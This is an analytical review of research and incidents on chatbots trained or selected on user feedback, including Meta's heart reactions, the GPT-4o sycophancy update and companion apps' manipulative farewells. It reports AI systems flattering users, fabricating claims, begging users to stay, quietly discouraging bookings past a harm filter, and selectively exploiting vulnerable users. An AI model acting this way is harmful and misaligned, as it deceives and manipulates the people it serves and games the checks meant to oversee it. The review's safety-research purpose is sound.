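On the other hand, the agreeable chatbot in the experiment endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 widely used models on 2,000 forum posts in which other users had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average. The researchers think that optimizing for user satisfaction has probably already made models more agreeable, but none of their experiments trained a model, so they didn't test this explanation.

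### Choosing among three chatbots

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) includes an experiment with the neutral option that Cheng and colleagues lacked. Its 500 participants had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then picked the one they would most like to keep talking to. The sycophantic chatbot was the choice of 54.6%, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. Neither the order of the chatbots nor the topics discussed made a detectable difference.

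People who picked the sycophantic chatbot were especially likely to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. They weren't significantly more or less likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. People who picked the challenging chatbot were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

Judging by these choices, a company choosing one style for everybody would do best with the sycophantic chatbot, even though 45.4% of people wanted something else. A company that could personalize would do better still by flattering only the people who like it. The experiment doesn't show whether the two groups differ in ways a chatbot could recognize, and wanting to continue a pleasant conversation is very different from rewarding advice to relapse into drug use. But the result makes it hard to argue that only a tiny fraction of people respond well to sycophancy.

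### Users who notice

People can recognize sycophancy, at least when asked about it. Participants in an experiment for *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) rated highly sycophantic chatbots 2.32 standard deviations higher on sycophancy than less sycophantic ones. If the ratings follow bell curves, a random rating of a highly sycophantic chatbot would exceed a random rating of a less sycophantic one about 95% of the time. The gap in perceived uncritical agreement was smaller in personal conversations (1.53 points) than in moral ones (1.97 points), mostly because people saw even the less sycophantic chatbots as rather agreeable when the subject was personal.

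People who recognize flattery when a questionnaire asks about it may not think of it when they rate an answer. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants described the sycophantic chatbot with words like "objective" and "fair" about as often as they did the disapproving one.

Some users who notice sycophancy also test for it or try to suppress it. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, analysed about 3,600 posts and 140,000 comments written in the second half of 2025 on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Users described testing the chatbot with bad business ideas, pretending to be someone else when they asked about their own work, and checking whether its answer changed when they rephrased a question. Some compared its answers with those of Claude or Gemini. Many found the praise irritating, and one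 said they wanted to scream whenever an answer opened with a compliment. Others tried to suppress the praise by changing their prompts.

We can't infer from these comments how common such reactions are, because the researchers collected them by searching for words related to sycophancy. Their estimate that 9.46% of the discussion expressed serious concern covers only people who were already talking about the subject. But the comments show that sycophancy can also lower a chatbot's ratings. Noshin and colleagues also cite experiments in which sycophancy combined with a very friendly manner reduced trust, because people found the agreement insincere. The results of Cheng and colleagues hint at this too. In their study, a warm, informal tone reduced the gain in moral trust from sycophancy by 0.57 points, which was nearly the whole gain, though the estimate is very uncertain.

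Complaints from annoyed users may not correct the problem, because most of them are about conspicuous habits, such as calling every question brilliant. Training will remove those habits if they get bad ratings, but it won't remove a one-sided account of a user's argument with their sister if the user never realizes that it is one-sided. Feedback from observant users could therefore make a chatbot's sycophancy less obvious without making it less harmful.

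### Other reasons for a thumbs up

Sharma, McCain and colleagues suggest instead that users may give high ratings because they want to defer. Users in the flagged conversations typically asked for verdicts and scripts, with questions like "what should I do?", and seldom objected to what they got. Anthropic argues that these users were not passively manipulated, because they gave up their judgement voluntarily and Claude went along. Deference can also be sensible. Someone who hates writing difficult emails and has a chatbot draft them loses little that they care about.

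This explanation is more convincing for scripts and plans than for beliefs, where Claude's most common problem was validating what the user already thought. Someone who asks "am I crazy?" about a suspected conspiracy appears to be asking for an honest assessment. An answer of "CONFIRMED" can therefore be manipulative even if the user keeps asking for that answer.

People may also have good reasons to rate warm answers highly. Noshin and colleagues found that users dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often seek out affirming answers and describe them as helpful, and they argue that removing sycophancy altogether may be a mistake. It is less clear whether this comfort does lasting good. *Who's in Charge?* cites two randomized trials of sustained conversation with AI, by Kirk and others and by Luettgau and others, and neither found a discernible long-term benefit to well-being.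 People may still enjoy the support without being worse off for it.

Both explanations would make some of the ratings more legitimate, but training still can't separate those ratings from the others.

Users who regretted sending a message that Claude had written for them gave those conversations low ratings, so feedback collected later would probably catch some harm that an immediate rating misses. It would catch less of the harm to people who still believe what the chatbot told them.

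### How much of the feedback can be gamed

The evidence is fairly strong that ordinary people reward mild sycophancy. Paid participants rated it higher than disapproval in all three experiments by Cheng and colleagues, and slightly more than half of those in the three-chatbot experiment preferred it to both alternatives. Nobody has published ratings that compare harmful answers with good ones for the severe behaviour in the simulations, such as telling a recovering addict to take heroin. The Claude data come closest, but they combine severe cases with many more moderate ones.

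Average ratings also don't show what share of users is gameable. The 0.46-point gain in quality ratings in the live chat could mean that everyone rated the agreeable chatbot about half a point higher, or that a quarter of people rated it nearly two points higher and the rest didn't care. Cheng and colleagues tested demographics, personality and attitudes to AI, and found no trait that significantly changed how much sycophancy raised people's ratings. This is slight evidence that the preference is widespread but mild. If so, training on this feedback would make a chatbot more agreeable with everyone, and would be less likely to produce the selective behaviour that Williams and colleagues saw, in which a chatbot exploited 2% of users and treated the rest well.

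A chatbot can treat vulnerable users differently only if they show signs of vulnerability, as many do. About one Claude conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, and disempowerment potential was more common where vulnerability was greater. A chatbot could learn from these signs if vulnerable people also rated harmful answers above good ones, but the published results don't break ratings down by vulnerability. They also count conversations rather than people, so they can't show whether a few people reward such answers every day or many people do so once.

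Companies could learn much more from data they already have by comparing how similar users rated different answers to similar questions, and whether those users came back. In the experiments, people said they would use the chatbot again, but nobody checked whether they did. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings also don't show what makes people stay longer or return the next day.

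## Products optimized on live user feedback

Some companies have trained or selected chatbots based on their own users' reactions and then described what changed. The most detailed account is Meta's study of heart emojis, in which Han and colleagues trained a model on reactions from a live product and tested it on users of the same product.

### Heart reactions at Meta

People who talk to the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a message to leave a heart, and do so for about 0.1% of messages. Han's team chose this signal partly because it was associated with retention. If the share of hearts on a new user's first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user would still be active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs up. These are correlations, and people who already like a chatbot probably both leave hearts and come back.

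The reward model was trained on a million messages, a tenth of which had received a heart, with up to ten preceding turns of conversation included for each. Given one message with a heart and one without, it scored the one with the heart higher about 85% of the time. But it was poor at distinguishing accurate answers from inaccurate ones, and it gave low scores to some appropriate refusals, because users seldom leave a heart when a chatbot refuses a request. Filtering the training data barely helped, so the researchers relied on a separate safety reward to correct for this.

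They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Training weighted helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3 for all three versions, but weighted hearts at 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In a live A/B test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | Heart weight 0 | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
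| Violations in a safety test | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Han and colleagues describe the losses in helpfulness as 4% and 16%. These percentages mean little because a reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry formula has no fixed zero, so adding ten points to every score would change the percentages but not the model's predictions. Under the formula, a gap of 0.25 points implies that annotators would prefer the original model's answer to the most heart-optimized model's about 56% of the time.

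The models said "bye" more often because people tend to leave a heart as a conversation ends. In the training data, messages containing the word were twice as likely to get a heart. The two heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original, and the version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user typing gibberish.

This trick probably explains little of the gain. The 28% increase is 280 extra hearts per million messages. If each of the roughly 21,000 additional goodbyes doubled the chance of a heart from 0.1% to 0.2%, they would account for only 21 of those 280. Most of the rest presumably came from the more cheerful tone, which the researchers found both with a sentiment classifier and in their own reading.

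Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship, where they had also been most common before the training, so the increase is not clear evidence of early targeting. The breakdown is also by topic, so it can't show whether the model treated dependent users differently from independent users who raised the same subject.

The researchers also propose using the reward model to decide which versions to release. They used it to score ten earlier models, none trained on hearts, on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts. The average scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in live heart reactions. Meta could therefore block a version predicted to get fewer hearts before any user saw it. Han and colleagues recommend combining this check with others for helpfulness, factuality and safety, since on its own it would mostly favour a positive tone. Even then, this rule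 would let users' reactions shape models that had never trained on them, and a version that refused more requests would be at a disadvantage.

### The GPT‑4o update

Meta's three versions were part of an experiment, but in April 2025 OpenAI gave all ChatGPT users a model trained partly on users' ratings. OpenAI withdrew it within days.

OpenAI usually tests many small changes to a model separately, then combines them. This update changed how the model used feedback, memory and recent data, and added a reward signal based on thumbs up and thumbs down. The combined model did well in most offline tests, and the small group of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said it felt slightly off, but they were mainly concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and it decided to launch the update.

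The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. On Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt in response to what it had seen, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI was more certain about these events than about their cause:

| Claim | How OpenAI qualified it |
|---|---|
| The update added a reward signal from thumbs up and thumbs down | Stated as fact |
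| Some testers had doubts, and the company launched anyway | Stated as fact |
| Several changes that looked good separately caused sycophancy together | An "early assessment" that each "may have played a part" |
| Together they weakened the main reward signal, which had held sycophancy in check | "We believe" |
| User feedback amplified the shift | "Likely" |
| Memory makes sycophancy worse | Seen in some cases, with no evidence of a broad effect |

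An invented example shows how harmless-looking changes could combine in this way. Suppose a flattering answer scores one point lower than an honest one on the main reward but two points higher on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The other new signals score both answers the same.

| Weight on main reward | Weight on thumbs | Weight on other new signals | Net advantage of flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
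| 100% | 0% | 0% | −1.00 |
| 75% | 25% | 0% | −0.25 |
| 70% | 0% | 30% | −0.70 |
| 45% | 25% | 30% | +0.05 |

A team testing either change alone would find that training still discouraged flattery. OpenAI hasn't published its weights, so outsiders can't check whether this happened. Its account also doesn't compare the update with the same update trained without the thumbs signal, which would be the most direct test of the cause.

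New York Times reporters later interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). According to the article, the company called the April version HH. Four employees said HH stood out in A/B tests because users preferred its answers and were more likely to return daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to validate users and keep conversations going. After the rollback, staff concluded that the training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. This diagnosis is firmer than OpenAI's public one, but it rests on employees' accounts.

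If this account is right, users' approval influenced HH both in training, which made the model more likely to write what users liked, and in the A/B test, which measured whether users liked the result. Such a test is very unlikely to catch a fault that users enjoy.

Many people didn't enjoy it for long. Vocal users complained immediately, and one got the model to say that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential as a business. OpenAI's first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. This is plausible, since people can tire of flattery. The people who complained may also never have been typical of those who pressed thumbs up.

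### Before and after the rollback

The rollback didn't end the problem, because OpenAI returned to a version from late March that was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, the chief executive, acknowledged this at the time, writing that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT too "sycophant-y and annoying". The March version drew far less public anger, which fits the idea that complaints mostly lead companies to remove the flattery that users notice. OpenAI's leaders had also begun to receive strange emails in March from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The thumbs signal can't explain those emails, because OpenAI didn't add it until April.

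Earlier training on users' choices might have made 4o more flattering. A Wall Street Journal article quoted in ziyunli's *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google* describes a method OpenAI called "local user preference optimization". ChatGPT showed users two answers side by side, millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained 4o on which ones they chose. Unlike separate thumbs ratings, these choices show directly whether a user prefers the more flattering answer. People involved in the training said early versions with a lot of this training improved little on internal tests of science or reasoning, even though the finished model was very popular.

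Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by April 2025 OpenAI's product team was also using the rate at which people came back each day or week as an important measure of success. A company spokesperson said that OpenAI pays attention to return visits because they are a sign that ChatGPT is useful. They often are, but people also return to a chatbot they have come to depend on.

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced 4o with GPT‑5, which was less validating and pushed back more against delusions. Some users said that it was cold and that they had lost a friend. After the backlash, the company gave paying subscribers access to 4o again, as The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* recounts. In October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. A company can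 reach such a goal by making its answers better, but some of OpenAI's most attached customers had just asked for the more sycophantic behaviour back, which put pressure on the company independently of any training algorithm.

OpenAI retired 4o on 13 February 2026. It cited falling use, but according to Mint's *Inside OpenAI’s decision to kill the AI model that people loved*, officials also said internally that they found it hard to contain the model's potential for harm. That month a California judge decided to consolidate 13 lawsuits over suicides, suicide attempts, breakdowns and a killing. Lawyers for the victims allege that 4o put engagement ahead of safety, but the reporting on the cases doesn't establish what the model was trained to do.

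### Choosing replies that keep people talking

Chai, a companion app, was selecting replies for engagement two years before the GPT‑4o update. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) started with GPT‑J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. They had fine-tuned it on novels because ordinary dialogue made it dull. The chatbot wrote four candidate replies to each message, and a reward model picked one without changing the chatbot's weights.

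The reward model learned from what users did. One version counted a reply as good if the user kept talking afterwards, and another did so if the user didn't press the button for a different reply. The researchers compared these versions with the unassisted chatbot on new users over 30 days.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
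| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Selecting replies that prolonged conversations made conversations longer, but selecting replies that people didn't reject was about twice as effective at bringing users back, though the retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 points. A company that wants users to return therefore has some reason not to maximize conversation length.

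Ratings were less useful. Users gave the maximum of four stars to 84% of the replies they rated, and a reward model that predicted four-star ratings had no clear effect on conversation length. A reward model that predicted ratings of at least two stars lengthened conversations by 8.7%.

The best versions in the study increased conversation length by up to 70%. Irvine and colleagues treated engagement as the critical property of a social chatbot and measured nothing else, so their results don't show whether the selected replies were funnier, more flattering or more manipulative. They also planned to alternately retrain the chatbot and the reward model on the latest conversations.

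When a user says they have to go, a reward model that predicts continued conversation could choose a reply that begs them to stay over one that wishes them good night. This would happen if past users usually answered the first kind of reply and left after the second. Meta's models, which were optimized on hearts from users, learned the opposite behaviour and ended conversations early. The resulting behaviour therefore depends heavily on which live engagement signal a system is optimized on.

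### Appeals at the moment of goodbye

Companion apps often beg users to stay. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first found that people said goodbye to chatbots in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations in three datasets. They then tested six apps, 200 times each. In each test, GPT‑4o played a user and exchanged four messages with the companion, then a program sent a farewell and recorded the reply.

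Two people checked each reply for emotional manipulation. They found it in 59% of replies from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.ai and 13.5% from Chai, an average of 37.4% across the five apps. The sixth app, Flourish, is a wellness companion run by a public benefit corporation, and none of its replies were manipulative. The apps' replies were real but the users' side was simulated, although the paper calls the messages "real farewells".

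To measure the effect on people, the researchers had 1,161 adults talk to a GPT‑4 companion for 15 minutes, say goodbye, and receive either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative ones copied from the apps. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In another experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app. The table combines these results with how often each tactic appeared among the apps' manipulative replies. (Some replies used more than one.)

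| Tactic | Share of manipulative replies in apps | Messages sent after goodbye | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | – | 0.23 | 46 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 0.98 | 48 |
| Claiming to need the user | 21% | 0.93 | 70 |
| Demanding an answer | 20% | 1.46 | 60 |
| Hinting at something left to say | 16% | 3.60 | 43 |
| Physically restraining the user in role-play | 13% | 1.59 | 74 |

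All five tactics kept people in the conversation longer than a neutral farewell did. The hint worked through curiosity, and the other tactics seemed to work partly by making people angry enough to reply. Enjoyment did not explain the effect, and guilt had no measurable role, though guilt might matter more to someone who has used the same companion for months. The researchers also read a sample of the conversations that people continued. In three quarters of them, the person said again that they were leaving, which an engagement metric counts as another message.

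These replies fit the definition of manipulation better than anything in Meta's study. The hint about something left to say is especially worrying, because it kept people in the conversation longest and didn't make them significantly more likely to want to quit. A company that tested farewells on live users and looked at both outcomes would probably keep using it.

### Learned, selected or written

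De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether these replies came from optimization, developers' prompts or side effects of fine-tuning. In their data, the two most common tactics produced the fewest extra messages. This suggests that the apps had not closely optimized their farewells for continued conversation, because such optimization should have made the hint common and the least effective tactics rare. Chai had published a method for selecting replies that keep people talking, yet it had the lowest rate of manipulative replies among the five apps that produced any.

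This evidence isn't strong. The experiment tested only one example of each tactic, on paid strangers, and lonely users may respond more to a companion that claims to need them. Chai may also have changed its system after 2023. But the pattern makes it harder to assume that live feedback produced the apps' replies.

The farewells could also have arisen in other ways. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers talked to popular characters, and Character.ai advertises millions of characters created by its users. Someone who writes a jealous boyfriend will get jealous farewells without any further training. If people then choose him over calmer characters and the app shows popular ones first, their choices have selected the behaviour even though the company never tested it. The models' training data also includes plenty of fiction in which people beg their lovers to stay.

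Developers could also have written the appeals into prompts. They have a motive, because all five apps make money from engagement through some mix of subscriptions, purchases and advertising. Flourish shows that a companion app can work without such replies, but it differs from the others in purpose, audience and business model, so we can't tell which of these explains the absence. To find out, someone would need the apps' prompts, training records and A/B test results.

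### Data, ratings and advertising

Companies disclose more about whether they train on conversations than about what they reward their models for. *ChatGPT Trains on Your Chats by Default* (The AI Downside, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI's documentation, the company trains on consumer conversations unless the user opts out and excludes business customers' data by default. A model can train on a conversation just by learning to predict its text, so users can't tell from this setting whether OpenAI also rewards the model for longer chats or return visits.

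According to published accounts, OpenAI looks at side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, besides thumbs ratings, when it tests new versions. After the GPT‑4o rollback, it said it would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. Meta's researchers want to explore retention and trust as rewards. Signals measured over a longer period could discourage quick flattery but reward slower forms of influence, such as fostering dependence.

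Advertising could strengthen the incentive, because each extra message gives an app another chance to show an ad. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all carried ads when De Freitas's team tested them. Competition briefly slowed OpenAI's move into advertising. Fortune (2025) reported in December that Altman had delayed the plans so that staff could concentrate on improving ChatGPT.

### Whether any product learned to single people out

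In the simulated therapy experiment, the chatbot learned to exploit 2% of users and treat the rest well. None of these products is known to have singled out a small group of users in this way. Meta's models became more cheerful and said goodbye too often, and GPT‑4o flattered so many people that strangers compared screenshots. The farewell appeals appeared after four messages from a user who was new to the app.

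The reported harms to vulnerable ChatGPT users don't show that the model targeted them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with the chatbot. Nine went to hospital and three died. A model that agrees with everyone will do the most damage to people with dangerous beliefs or plans, even if it has learned nothing about who they are. Targeting would mean that the model treated these people worse than it treated others who sent similar messages, and the cases don't include that comparison.

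The feedback may well have contained enough information to learn from. If 2% of Meta's users were gameable and left hearts as often as everyone else, about 2,000 of the 100,000 hearts in the training data came from them. The reward model's input also included the preceding conversation, which could have contained signs of loneliness or dependence. Meta could investigate whether the reward model detected these signs by comparing its three versions on messages from different kinds of user. Outsiders can't make this comparison because they don't have the models or the conversations.

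OpenAI might have missed targeting as well. After GPT‑5 came out, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. An A/B test with 100,000 people would include about 70 of them, far too few to affect an average rating or return rate. The company would have had to examine their conversations separately. When it released HH, it wasn't yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress.

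## Preventing and detecting manipulation learned from feedback

OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update within days because users complained. Flattery that nobody notices, or that reaches only a few vulnerable people, doesn't prompt complaints, so developers have to prevent it during training or look for it themselves. Williams and colleagues tried both approaches on their simulated therapist, booking assistant and other chatbots, and were surprised by how poorly the usual precautions worked.

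### Adding safety data

Training on user feedback can weaken a model's safety training, so one precaution is to continue the safety training at the same time. Williams and colleagues mixed in examples from two public collections of human judgements, Anthropic's HH-RLHF and PKU SafeRLHF. Each item is a pair of answers, and the researchers used the preferred answer as a good example and the other as a bad one.

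Even when these safety examples made up 75% of the training data, they did little to reduce the therapy chatbot's harmful behaviour. A likely reason is that the two kinds of data seldom conflict, so a model can learn from both. It learns how to answer strangers who ask dangerous questions from the safety examples, and how to answer a dependent user who wants permission to gamble from the simulated ratings.

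### Filtering out harmful conversations

An outside reader can usually see that a chatbot shouldn't encourage someone to relapse, whatever rating the user gave it. The researchers therefore had GPT‑4o-mini read the conversations before each round of training and remove the harmful ones. They tried four versions of this filter. One had a generic instruction to identify harmful behaviour, and another had a longer list of principles. A third rated harm from 1 to 5 and removed anything above 2. The last used the generic instruction but added the harmful conversations to the bad examples instead of removing them.

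Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly the best. In the booking environment, it stopped the chatbot from learning to lie about reservations, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead. Discouraging users is probably harder to detect, since a user with a false reservation will eventually find out. The filter had access to the error messages, and its instructions gave hiding an error from the user as an example of deception. It still let many of the discouraging replies through, perhaps because a reply such as a question about the weather in New York contains no false statement. It also missed many of the advice chatbot's nudges towards risky behaviour.

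In the therapy and politics environments, the filter did detect the harm. The conversations that passed the filter were much less harmful than the chatbot's average output, but the chatbot still learned harmful behavior from these borderline cases.

Extending the earlier bell-curve example, in which the simulated user always prefers the more indulgent reply, shows how this can happen. Suppose the filter removes every reply more than two standard deviations more indulgent than the original average. At first this is only about 2% of replies. The best-rated sixteenth of the remaining replies are a little below the limit, and training the chatbot to imitate them raises the average. The average keeps rising until it almost reaches the limit, where the best-rated sixteenth are no more indulgent than the average reply and imitating them changes nothing. But replies still vary around that average,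 so about 48% are now over the limit.

The filter restricts what the model learns from, but not what it writes afterwards. Consistent with this, Williams and colleagues found that the filter was removing a large share of the conversations in most environments. Users like these often give their worst ratings to cautious replies. Training then uses those replies as bad examples, which pushes the model further away from caution.

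### The starting model and the training method

If filters are unreliable, a developer might hope that a better starting model would resist learning to manipulate users. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, adapted three of the environments and trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half of the simulated users were gameable.

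Eshuijs and colleagues trained their model with GRPO, which has the model write several replies to the same message and reinforces those that score better than the rest. Williams and colleagues instead compared 160 conversations at a time and trained on the ten best. If a model writes a harmful reply once in 1,000 attempts, there is a 15% chance that one appears among 160 conversations, and if the simulated user rates it highly enough, it becomes one of that round's ten good examples. Eshuijs and colleagues used groups of five replies, so only about one group in 200 would contain a harmful reply. In the other groups, the model would learn from differences between harmless replies. They conclude that this kind of training preserves some of the protection from a model's earlier safety training.

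Larger models resisted learning harmful behavior better in some environments but not in others. In the therapy environment, they learned less selective harm than small ones, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and harm. In the advice and politics environments, they learned more, with correlations of +0.81 and +0.72. Follow-up tests traced the reversal to features such as whether the instructions cast the chatbot as a therapist and whether it had to infer the type of user from their writing style. In the therapy environment, a chatbot could also earn high ratings safely, and larger models were better at doing so. These models are small and fairly old, so the figures may not carry over to current ones, but they are evidence against assuming that more capable models are safer.

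### Penalizing manipulative tactics

A penalty lowers the score for manipulation, whereas a filter only removes examples. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) tested penalties on two small Qwen models that argued criminal cases from London's Old Bailey court. The model being trained played the prosecutor, and another model played a juror who reported a probability of conviction after each of three exchanges. Training rewarded the prosecutor for raising that probability. Against a stubborn juror, who started at 10%, the prosecutor invented about one claim per case before training and more than six afterwards.

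The best results came from combining a penalty for manipulative strategies with guidance on acceptable ones and a few clean demonstrations. The models then balanced persuasiveness and honesty similarly to GPT‑5.4-mini and GPT‑5.5. Making them better at detecting fabrications didn't reliably help on its own.

This is more encouraging than the filtering results, but cheating was easy to check for in the courtroom. Each case came with a complete list of evidence, so the judging model could identify invented claims by checking them against the list. No such list exists for a conversation about a user's marriage, so a penalty there would depend on a judge's opinion. The booking experiment showed that a model can learn tactics a judge doesn't recognize.

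### Penalizing changes in taste

Other researchers have tried to change what the system gains from influencing people. Carroll and colleagues did this in their recommender simulation without deciding which changes of taste are bad. They named a few that they were willing to trust and penalized departures from them. One reference point was the user's initial tastes, and the other was the tastes the user would have developed with random recommendations. The recommender's score for each item the user chose became

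r(current tastes) + ν₁ · r(initial tastes) + ν₂ · r(tastes under random recommendations),

where r is the engagement the item would produce in someone with those tastes, and ν₁ and ν₂ set the strength of the extra terms. An item that scores well only because the recommender has changed the user does badly on the other two. The researchers gave all three terms equal weight.

| Tastes used to score the recommendations | Long-horizon recommender | Same recommender with the penalty |
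|---|---|---|
| The user's tastes at each step | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| The user's initial tastes | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| The tastes the user would have developed with random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The penalty almost eliminated the conflict between the user's earlier and later tastes, but it reduced engagement by 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this reduction slight. However, the short-sighted recommender scored 5.71 on engagement with no penalty, so a company using these weights would lose everything it gained by looking further ahead. A smaller penalty would presumably reduce engagement less. The approach also worked when the researchers trained the recommender on a model of users learned from past choices, which is what a real platform would have to do.

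The method penalizes good changes along with bad ones. If a recommender introduces someone to jazz and they come to love it, their new taste counts against the system unless random recommendations would have had the same effect. Carroll and colleagues accept this drawback for the sake of caution.

Chatbot training already includes a penalty that limits how far the model's wording drifts from that of an earlier version. This penalty does not directly limit how much the model changes users' beliefs and wishes, and a small change in wording can have a large effect on someone deciding whether to take their medication. A closer equivalent to the recommender penalty would compare users' later beliefs and wishes with those of people who had talked to the earlier version, but the data for that comparison would be much harder to collect.

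### Removing the reward for influence

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, by Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, proposes that a system should be free to affect people but gain nothing from doing so. The researchers call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what should happen to it and easy to harm it deliberately. A person's political beliefs are an example. During training, each action a earns

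the reward that would follow from a if the delicate part had developed as it does under a harmless default action.

They illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person standing beside a river blocks the short path. Pushing the person into the river and taking the short path earns a reward of 10, while taking the long path earns 1. If training calculates the reward as though the person were still standing there, pushing them gains nothing and the agent goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short path, because it still responds to changes in the delicate part of the world but has no reason to cause them.

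The researchers then applied the method to Krueger and colleagues' simulated news recommender, treating users' interests as delicate. Interests drifted more slowly, the recommendations remained about as accurate, and training took less than 15% longer. Developers can calculate how a simulated user would have reacted if their interests had developed differently, but on a real platform they would have to estimate this. The researchers explain that experiments generally can't measure it beyond a single step without further assumptions.

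Removing the incentive to influence users also makes a system safe only if any unintended influence is harmless, a condition the researchers call stability. Their simulation did not meet this condition, because even random recommendations changed users' interests. They suggest that political beliefs may be more stable, since people are influenced from many directions, but they acknowledge that stability is difficult to prove.

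Applying the method to a chatbot raises another problem, because good answers often work by changing what the user believes. If the developer treated all of a user's beliefs as delicate, a correct warning about a drug would receive no reward for making the user more careful. The developer would have to treat something narrower as delicate, such as the user's dependence on the chatbot, and find a way to measure it.

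### Asking people how they want to change

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, object that both remedies ignore what users think of changes to their preferences. Someone may enjoy a film and wish they didn't, and one of the researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them. A recommender that avoided changing anyone's tastes would not help him.

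One proposal is that a recommender should predict how an item would change a person and ask for their consent before showing it, much as film classifications warn viewers about a film's content. The recommender could also show users what it has inferred about them, such as a liking for 1970s musicals, and let them correct it.

The idea suits some of the cases in the therapy simulation. A man trying to stay sober may want permission to drink tonight but wish, overall, that he didn't want it. If he had stated that wish on a calmer day, a developer could score replies against it instead of relying on his rating in the moment.

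Ashton and Franklin did not test their proposal experimentally, and it requires predicting how each recommendation will affect a particular person. They believe that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences, but don't know how easily a system could change a person's meta-preferences to obtain consent. A system rewarded for obtaining consent would also have an incentive to word its request persuasively.

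### Ratings given after the consequences

Another remedy is to give people better information without trying to change how they judge it. When people rate advice immediately, they rely on how they expect things to turn out, and the chatbot can raise that expectation without improving the advice. In *RLHS* (2025), Liang, Hu and colleagues instead show evaluators what happened, or a simulation of what would probably happen, before asking for a rating.

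In simplified form, an immediate rating reflects

Σ b(s) · U(s),

where U(s) is how well the user's decision would turn out if the world were in state s, and b(s) is the probability the user gives to that state after talking to the chatbot. A rating with hindsight replaces b(s) with P(s), a probability from a simulator that hasn't seen the conversation. The chatbot can change b(s) by talking but can't change P(s). It can still improve its score by helping the user make a better decision. According to Liang and colleagues, this works even if the simulator is somewhat wrong, because its mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot said and the chatbot has no reason to exploit them.

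They tested the method on a chatbot that helped simulated customers choose between three products. Only the chatbot could see the products' features. A customer who bought nothing got a utility of 0, and one whose purchase lacked a required feature got −1. For a suitable purchase, the utility was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so a customer who paid $1,000 when the cheapest suitable one was $800 got 0.8.

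When the simulated customers gave feedback immediately, satisfaction rose during training but utility fell below zero. The chatbot learned, for example, to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when they didn't. When the customers found out whether their purchase met the requirement before giving feedback, satisfaction and utility rose together, and the chatbot said that no television on offer was suitable. Restaurant recommendations and advice on courses showed similar patterns.

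They then tested two trained versions of the shopping chatbot on 200 people, who rated the chatbot before and after learning the outcome.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The ratings before the outcome were nearly identical, but slightly higher for the worse chatbot. An A/B test that collected only these ratings would have given a company no reason to prefer the honest version.

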